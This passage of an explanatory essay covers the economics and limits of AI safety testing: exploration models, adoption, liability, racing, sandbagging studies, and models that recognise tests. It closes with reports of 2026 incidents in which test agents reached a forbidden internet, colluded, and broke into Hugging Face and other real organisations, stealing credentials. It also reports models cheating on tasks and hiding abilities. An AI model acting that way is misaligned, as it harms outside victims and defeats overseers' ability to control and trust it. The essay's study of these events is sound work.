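| 40% to 50% | One | Both |
| Above 50% | Both | Both |

In both middle rows, too few people experiment, because each ignores what the other would learn.

Better communication can lower the joint payoff from experimenting. Consider two people who start with a 45% chance that an idea is good, where each sees the other's result only with some probability. Both experiment while that probability is below 56%, but above it one of them stops and waits for news. Their joint payoff drops by a quarter at that threshold and doesn't recover until the probability reaches 83%. Manso and Pourbabaee show that these sudden drops disappear in very large groups, but that for some starting beliefs, extra connections eventually stop bringing any gain. The model concerns promising ideas rather than hazards, but developers who agree to share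 safety results face the same temptation to let someone else produce them.

Learning through use can still run into this problem in a well-known way, even though millions of users try things for their own purposes. Suppose an assistant can do a task by two methods, one that works 80% of the time and one that works 60% of the time. If people try each method once, there is a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance that the better one fails and the worse one works.

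If everyone then picks the method with the higher success rate so far, nobody returns to the better method, because its recorded success rate stays at zero and the other method's can't fall that low. Each later user loses 0.2 on average, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of users.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies whether it helps if each user makes several choices in a row and so has a personal reason to experiment. It does in special cases. For example, if results are certain and a user with two tries needs only one good result, the first user tries both methods and settles the question for everyone. But when results are partly random, there is always some chance that users as a group give up on the better option after a limited number of tries, so total regret still grows in proportion to time. This holds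 for any fixed number of choices per user, and whether users care about their total, best or worst result.

Banihashem and colleagues conclude that someone outside the group has to drive the exploration. In their model, every user sees the full record of earlier results. This favors learning through use, because real users often see very little of that record.

### When one group's presence raises another's costs

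Exploration can also burden some groups of users more than others. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) measures how much the presence of a majority changes the losses of a minority that uses the same learning system. In its model, the majority's presence can make the minority much worse off, even though the system gets more data and a single policy is best for both groups.

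Their example, based on driving directions, uses a standard algorithm that favours options it knows little about. The minority's regret stays constant when they are the only users, but grows at least in proportion to √T, where T is the number of users, when the majority is also present. Ignoring constants, that is on the order of 1,000 after a million users.

This can happen, for example, when the algorithm has learned from the majority's trips how good one bridge is. It then has no reason to test that bridge further, and it sends minority drivers over a less familiar one to collect data on it.

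In a slight variation of the example, the minority instead does far better with the majority present. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes, or even come close. A developer therefore can't fix the problem simply by pooling everyone's data or by keeping groups apart.

The problem nearly disappears when users' situations vary enough. Choosing what suits each user then provides the same information as deliberate experiments, and an algorithm that always picks the option that looks best does almost as well as possible for the minority. This helps with common uses of AI, which produce very varied data, but it helps less with hazards that ordinary use rarely triggers.

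If some exploration is unavoidable, the groups still have to divide it. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) applies John Nash's theory of bargaining, which picks the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each could get without a deal. Suppose two hospitals would need 60 and 40 trials if each worked alone, but 60 trials are enough for both if they share results. Nash's solution gives the first hospital 40 trials and the second 20, so each saves 20. The method requires everyone who bears a burden to take part in the bargaining, and people harmed by an escaped test usually don't.

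### How fast to adopt a technology that may do harm

Other models treat the whole economy as the explorer. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes a new technology that grows faster than the old one and that each sector of the economy can adopt separately. With probability μ, the technology turns out to cause a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors already using it can't switch back, and the damage there continues.

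In this model, people learn by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ, so every year without one makes people more confident that none is coming. Their belief changes according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

If μ starts at 20% and λ is 10% a year, μ falls to about 8% after ten years without a disaster and 3% after twenty. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Adoption is typically slow at first and speeds up later.

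When a technology improves faster, it can be better to adopt it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows along with the technology's abilities. If damage grows forever at a rate g and is discounted at a rate ρ, its present value is proportional to 1/(ρ − g). With ρ at 5%, raising g from 2% to 4% triples this value. Delaying adoption sacrifices relatively little of the technology's benefit, because most of it lies far in the future. The result depends on damage being large and hard to reverse.

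Firms that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes tailored to each sector can correct this. If a government can't tailor its rules that closely, it can still improve matters by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover AI's harms only by using it. In his model, society chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. If AI is harmful and society adopts a fraction x of it in the first period, the harm comes to light with probability x.

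Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, with 40% probability, damage of 3, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. In the first period, full adoption is worth 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 on average. But it also shows whether the AI is harmful. In the 60% of cases where it isn't, society keeps using it, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54. The total is 0.34, so society should adopt the AI fully even though it expects a loss in the first period. This holds as long as the probability of harm is below about 49%.

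The calculation assumes that society can stop using the AI once the harm appears. If adoption is permanent, the best amount to adopt in the first period changes a great deal.

| Probability of harm | If nobody can learn | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

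These figures come from solving Gans's payoff equations directly, because some of the formulas in his January 2024 draft contain algebra errors. When adoption is permanent, the chance to learn makes an optimistic society more careful, so at 30% it holds back part of the technology in case bad news arrives. A mildly pessimistic society becomes bolder, and at 35% it adopts some of a technology it would otherwise have refused, to learn more about it.

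Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm without any adoption. In the example with a 40% probability of harm, a perfect lab test would make waiting one period worth 0.54, compared with 0.34 for adopting at once. An imperfect test would also make waiting the better choice if it caught more than about 72% of hazards.

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about where knowledge comes from, and the answer depends on the hazard. Laboratory tests can show whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but they are much less likely to show how years of AI tutoring affect students. Gans similarly notes that lab tests can identify direct effects but not those that appear once many people change their behaviour.

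*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning, because information comes from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. A firm decides how far to scale up and can't scale back down. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on the technology's scale that moves as public evidence comes in.

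The cap works because it restrains only a firm that wants to go faster than society would. A firm that stays below the cap keeps open the option to stop if bad news arrives, and society gains from that restraint. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway. In a version of the model with a limited number of technology levels, no other policy with the same guarantee has this property.

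Staged deployment with a regulator approving each step would look much like this. But the proof assumes the regulator can measure the technology's scale and stop the firm at the cap. The model also assumes that scaling up is irreversible, so its result doesn't contradict Gans's argument for moving quickly when a developer can withdraw its system.

### Requiring tests and imposing liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that it isn't enough for a government to order developers to test. In their model, a developer chooses how novel to make a system. More novel systems are more useful, but their harm is harder to predict. The developer bears only one household's share of the harm, so it gives that harm too little weight. A small trial reveals the harm exactly, and the developer then decides whether to release the system to everyone.

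| Policy | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Regulator controls testing and release, no liability | The developer makes the system too novel |
| Unlimited liability | The developer makes every choice correctly |
| Liability capped at revenue | The developer responds correctly to known harm, but tests too little and chooses the wrong level of novelty |
| Mandatory test, plus liability capped at revenue | Everything is right, except that some low-risk systems wait for a test they didn't need |

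In the pilot example, the last combination works because the mandatory pilot can reveal the hazard and liability gives the developer a reason to act on it. Suppose that revenue is 10 and that liability can't exceed it. Before any test, the developer expects to pay 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, although the average harm is 20. A pilot would save it only 0.16, so it won't spend 3 on one. But once a mandatory pilot has found the hazard, releasing the system would bring in 10 and cost 10 in liability. The developer would make no profit and would bear some of the harm itself, so it withdraws the system.

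The remaining loss comes from low-risk systems that reach the public late. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that this loss is small when the test is a small part of a product's life. The loss from a three-month test is small if people use the system for ten years, but large if a better one replaces it after six months. The model also depends on the test being accurate. If a real test misses a fifth of hazards, as the pilot does, the developer still pays for only a small part of the harm from the missed hazards.

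*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a revision of the same paper, reaches a different conclusion about liability. In the revised model, developers can be more optimistic about risk than the regulator. Even unlimited liability then fails, because a developer that expects less harm also expects to pay less for it. In the pilot example, a developer that bears all the harm but puts the hazard's probability at 0.3% instead of 2% expects the pilot to prevent only 2.4 in losses, so it won't pay the pilot's cost of 3.

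The regulator could charge a tax in advance, based on the harm it expects. But the tax would have to correct for the developer's beliefs to get the developer's decisions exactly right, and the regulator can't see those beliefs. If the regulator asked, developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend direct control. For a risky system, the regulator limits the number of people in the trial, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or order its withdrawal. If the risk looks low from the start, the developer can release the system at once.

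This seems to contradict the earlier finding that regulatory approval falls short, but the developer has different choices in the two models. Approval fails in the earlier model because the developer designs a system that is too novel. That can't happen in the 2026 model, where the developer has already designed the system. Neither paper's solution applies to a regulator who faces both optimism and overly ambitious designs.

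The 2026 result also favours the regulator because Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the same policy keeps useful systems from the public. Guerreiro and colleagues consider liability a good tool where developers know more than regulators and disagreement is small.

### Racing against rivals

The rival in the pilot example took sales worth 2. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, consider a much larger prize. Several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to transform the world, and a team can improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety. The danger can increase with more teams, more enmity between them, or more information about each other.

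In a version with two teams, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the higher value of capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, both teams get 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

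Suppose first that neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Each wins half the time, so a small increase in a team's safety level, s, raises its payoff by half the increase. The increase also lowers the team's chance of winning by the full amount, and losing instead of winning reduces its payoff by es. These effects balance when ½ = es, so with e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 50%.

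Now suppose both teams know that one of them leads by Δ. If the leader picks a safety level s, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to that team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it undercuts the leader whenever es > Δ. The leader therefore loses if it picks a safety level above Δ/e. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so with e = 1, average safety falls from 50% to 33%.

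Information reduces safety here because most races are close, and in a close race both teams know that a small cut in safety could decide the outcome. With five teams, average safety is 20% without information and 17% with it. Halving enmity, e, in the two-team race with public information raises average safety from 33% to 58%.

Even in this model, information can sometimes improve safety. When the lead is greater than a half, which happens in a quarter of two-team races, the leader can be safer than it would have chosen to be without knowing its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds the same two opposing effects in a more general setting. Teams compete less when they discover that the gap is wide, and reduce safety when they discover that it is narrow.

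This complicates the advice to share test results. A developer that reports its model can find unknown security flaws warns others about a hazard, but also shows rivals how capable the model is. Sharing methods for testing or containing a hazard reveals less about who is ahead.

All of these results assume that safety work slows a team down and that the first team to finish takes most of the prize. The first assumption would be weaker if testing also made a product more reliable, and the second would be weaker if customers switched easily between similar models. The percentages above come from a hypothetical race and aren't forecasts.

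### Predictions that the record can test

None of these models measures how developers behave, but several make predictions that testing and release records could support or contradict.

| Prediction | Where it comes from | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers test more for harms they would pay for themselves | Liability share | Spending on tests for lost customers or lawsuits, compared with tests for equally large harms to outsiders |
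| Testing gets shorter when a rival is about to release | Liability share with a rival | Testing periods before contested and uncontested launches |
| Developers test less for hazards that others have already studied | Jung and colleagues | Whether later developers repeat published tests or rely on them |
| Wide use reveals hazards that tests can't | Gans | Where and when people first found each known hazard |
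| Required tests seldom stop a release unless harm is costly to the developer | Guerreiro and colleagues | What developers do after a bad test result |
| Developers expect less harm than regulators do | Guerreiro and colleagues | Both sides' written forecasts, compared with what happens |
| News that the leaders are close together reduces safety work | Armstrong and colleagues | Testing before and after a rival catches up |

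Most of these comparisons need care. Testing periods could shrink because of fierce competition, or because automated tests now do in a day what used to take a month. A useful comparison would hold both the amount of testing work and the calendar time fixed. A developer may also cancel a release after testing without leaving a public record, which makes testing look less effective than it is.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of the voluntary trial in their 2026 economic model. Glasswing shows that a developer will sometimes limit access without a legal order. But Anthropic gave its partners access for defensive security work, so learning about the AI model's risks wasn't the only purpose. In the economic model, a developer worried about its own losses will run a trial voluntarily, but with more users than would be best for society, because it ignores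 most of the harm the trial could do to others. To check that prediction, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic learned from each additional partner and what risk that partner's access created for everyone else.

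## What capability tests find and miss in controlled experiments

The pilot in the earlier example caught 80% of hazards, and it would not have been worth its cost if it had caught only 66%. To learn how well real tests work, researchers have hidden abilities in models and asked testers to find them. They have also measured how much a model's score rises when testers try harder.

### One test from start to finish

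Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would let an unskilled criminal take over a company's computer network. The team first describes the threat in detail, including how much time and money the criminal has. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so some hazards go untested.

A testing team can't have the model attack a real victim, so it builds substitute tasks. UK AISI uses two kinds. One is a set of 71 puzzles in which the model has to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. The other, called The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a network. The puzzles provide plenty of data, but each covers only a small part of an attack. The simulated network is more realistic, but it is a single task, and a model that fails there might succeed on a network with a different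 layout.

The team then takes a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the tools a hacker would have, such as a command line, and lets it try each task many times. Security experts read the records of failed attempts. If an attempt failed because a program was missing from the test machine, they install the program and run the task again. The experts also do some of the tasks themselves for comparison.

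Testers should try about as hard as a criminal would to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that sets this standard and lists methods such as fine-tuning (further training on examples) and having several copies of the model work together. The review scores the policy at 75% on this point and calls for more detail, for example on how much computing power the developer would use for fine-tuning.

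Finally, the team compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once an attacker could complete 60% of the tasks with the model's help. If attackers have scored up to 20 points higher with earlier models than the testers did, the developer should add the safeguards at a score of 60 − 20 = 40%. A model that scores 45% therefore needs them, although a developer that used no margin would release it without them. It is hard to know whether the margin should be 20 points or 5.

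### How much the score depends on effort

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured what models gain from more computing and more attempts. The researchers gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. Each model attempted each task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right.

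| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget, in points | Gain from repeated answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
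| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so adding them together would be wrong. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the spread around it is nearly as large as the gain. But a developer that gives a model one attempt on a small budget could easily underestimate its ability by 10 points or more.

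This matters most for hacking. On UK AISI's puzzles, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues looked at were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, the oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high score. So for most of these models, even a test with a very high token limit gives only a lower bound on the score they could reach.

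The underestimate can also grow over time. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. If a developer keeps its testing budget fixed to compare successive models fairly, it will miss more and more of what its newest models can do.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked and can tell the model, but someone trying to make a pathogen may need weeks of laboratory work to check one answer. The study also gave full credit if any of a model's answers was right, which is more realistic for hacking than for making a pathogen.

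Better tools can raise scores as well. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote software and instructions to guide a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, through problems about what other people believe and want. The small model's score rose by an average of 0.275 over 72 runs, and every run beat its unaided score. This kind of help does less for models that already make few mistakes, but it means a test result can go out of date even if the model never changes, because someone may later build better tools for it.

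### Abilities hidden on purpose

The experiments on effort assume that the model isn't sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied whether testers could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had no hidden abilities, but the team gave some of them odd habits to mislead the testers. A second team had to work out which models were which.

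The testers spent 160 hours of staff time reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, because they missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers.

In the next round, the testers had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out both sandbaggers' full abilities, but honest models sometimes improved too, so the testers couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

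These results are more encouraging for a developer deciding whether to release a model than the scores suggest, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do. Training revealed that, although it didn't settle whether the model had been hiding anything. But this method requires a correct answer to the kind of question in the test. Training on other tasks didn't work, and for an ability that no human expert has, there may be no correct answer to show the model.

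The false accusations matter too. The earlier pilot example assumed that the pilot never condemns a safe system. If it wrongly condemns a share f of them, each mistake throws away a gain of 10, and the pilot's value falls from 2.8 to

2.8 − 9.8f.

The pilot then stops being worthwhile once it condemns about 29% of safe systems. The testers in the first round condemned all of them.

Five models and one team of testers are far too few to estimate a catch rate, and Taylor and colleagues offer no statistical guarantees. The abilities their sandbagging models hid may also have been unusually easy to bring out. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that when this is the case, success shows only that the ability was badly hidden. It is little evidence of whether the same method would work on a more capable model that hides an ability for its own reasons.

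### What a clean result proves

Suppose now that the testers have done everything well, run N independent tests and seen no failures. If the model fails with probability p each time, the chance of N clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

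p ≈ 3/N.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that fits the evidence reasonably well is 0.03%. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day, though there could be none. To lower this upper bound to one failure a day, testers would need 3 million clean tests, and to lower it to one a year they would need more than a billion.

If the true success rate is 0.03% per attempt, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

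Real tests are seldom independent. A developer might get its 10,000 tests by writing 100 scenarios and making 100 small variations of each. If all the variations of a scenario pass or fail together, the developer really has 100 tests, so the bound is 3% and the possible failures rise to 30,000 a day. Usually the variations are only partly alike. A standard correction divides the number of tests by

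1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of variations per scenario and r is the correlation between their results. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 tests are worth about 917, which allows roughly 3,300 failures a day.

Like the stopping rule of Li and colleagues, the formula requires tests that resemble real use. Tests usually don't, because customers have messier files and longer sessions than testers can run thousands of times. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't make them more realistic. The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

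### Models that recognise tests

That last assumption has become much weaker in 2026. OpenAI now says that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites a figure of 60% from Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, for one of the Chinese models, Kimi K2.6.

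Anthropic looks for signs that its models suspect a test in their internal activity as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not saying how the choices changed. If the model was more careful because it suspected a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

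A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task on which they tended to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated 53% of the time with it and 57% without it. The work took a few days and used a single task, which peralice chose because it seemed likely to show an effect, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

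Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but scores rose or fell substantially depending on whether the researchers told it the test's correct purpose or a wrong one. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose.

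I think these two results fit together better than they first appear to.

The line in peralice's prompt revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark, so it may have worked by revealing the purpose. Either way, a developer can't correct for test recognition by adding a few points as a safety margin, because models look safer than they are in some tests and less safe in others.

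Developers can compare test results with monitored real use, and OpenAI has started to track the difference between them. Developers can also read a model's reasoning. The evaluation group METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. This method works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

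### Why abilities are becoming harder to measure

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to do it. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly every task in the test, so the estimate depended on the few it failed. If a safety framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 was above or below it.

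METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Long tasks are expensive to prepare. If five people each did 50 tasks of 40 hours, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

Many important tasks also have no answer that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. People therefore still have to judge such work and design the tests themselves, while the models they are testing improve every few months.

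The human times that METR uses are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for this and found that the rate of progress hardly changed. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That shift equals nearly five months of progress if horizons double every four months, the rate that Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot. A capability threshold depends on the level a model has reached, so a reliable trend is of limited help.

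The tests may also overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real office work and real crimes are both messier than benchmarks, so a model that passes a hacking test might still fail against an actual company. But it would be risky to count on this, because attackers can choose the easiest victim, a freedom employees don't have with their work.

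### What outside testers need

Outside testers face all these problems with less access to the model. If they can use only the public product, its filters may hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave them with too little data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access.

| What testers get | What it lets them do | When it might be suitable |
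|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers, with basic information | Find weaknesses that show up in the answers | Small updates and low-risk models |
| Fine-tuning and a partial view of the model's internals, with more information | Bring out hidden abilities and estimate failure rates more precisely | Large jumps in ability |
| Full view of the internals, with detailed information | Look for dangerous abilities that prompts alone can miss | Releases that depend on the test result |

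The experiment by Taylor and colleagues particularly supports the second level. Their testers did badly with prompts, even when they could also see the models' internals. The method that finally brought out the hidden abilities required training the models.

Testers also need the right version of the model. UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Testers also need enough time, and they had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

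Testing also can't supply some information, such as what the training data contained and whether the company's own tests gave different results. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of such questions, and METR said the answers made it more confident that its results weren't misleading. But testers may not be free to share what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still disclose these cuts and publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the support for those conclusions on trust.

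Companies have reasons to be careful about giving testers access. A version of the model without refusals would be useful to a criminal who stole it from a tester. Someone who can see the probabilities behind each word may be able to work out the model's size and design. Testers who work for several companies could accidentally carry secrets between them. Company staff also have to set up and supervise the access, often just before a release, when they have the least time.

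*Expanding External Access* argues that companies can manage most of this with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a tester does, and a staff member who deals with the testers. It also suggests that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often invite outside testers when no law requires it. This argument is weak because the invitations show only that companies find limited access worthwhile, not that they would gain from giving more. Most of the benefit of deeper access goes to people outside the company, who would otherwise face hazards that testers with less access would miss.

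Fine-tuning is probably the best method to try first. Testers can send their examples to the company's servers and test the retrained model there, so the weights stay on those servers. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning on one example was enough.

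## Safety tests in 2026 that harmed outsiders

In 2026, several models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. None of those organisations had any part in the tests.

### How a test at OpenAI reached Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find a flaw in software and write a working attack. OpenAI had turned off its misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

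Most of the harm to Hugging Face came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, though GPT-5.6 Sol itself played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. It never meant to release the model, so Hugging Face was harmed by tests of a model it could never have used.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several early warnings. In May, agents that couldn't get the files they needed for training tasks began leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant for installing software. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, which was forbidden, and around that time an internal team saw both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

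On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the agents had been working together.

The agents were back on the internet the next day because the shared service still had unknown flaws, which they found. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to their tasks, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into its production systems.

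The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the test, though they also read some records of search queries.

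The hack could have done much more harm. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, using an AI system that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent, but the company didn't yet know whose agent it was. Hugging Face also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

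On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

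| Who found out | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | It had an intruder | Around 13 July |
| The public | Hugging Face had had an intruder | 16 July |
| OpenAI | Its agents were probably responsible | 20 July |
| Hugging Face | The agents were probably OpenAI's | 20 July |
| The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | 21 July |
| Owners of other services the agents had used | Agents had got into accounts on their services | OpenAI was still telling them on 28 July |

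OpenAI traced the attack only after its own agents had also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might eventually have identified the source.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a configuration error they could reach the internet.

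The first search missed some transcripts. In August, while preparing files for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

| Model | How it came to attack outsiders | What the affected parties lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Credentials, users' email addresses and chat histories, and a user account that the model deleted |
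| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, meant for a fictional company, in a public repository | 15 real systems ran the package; a security company lost credentials, and the model got into its live database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours, so it looked for another | Files, credentials, and control of an application and related cloud accounts |
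| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and couldn't end the task | Credentials, control of a system whose settings the model changed, and one person's private information |

On 27 July, Anthropic tried to notify the organisations involved in the first three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. This is worrying because an organisation that doesn't know its passwords have been compromised has no reason to change them.

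In July, Anthropic described the Opus 4.7 case as the theft of credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In its September assessment, it also listed the chat histories and the deleted account.

### Incidents at UK AISI, Meta and Google

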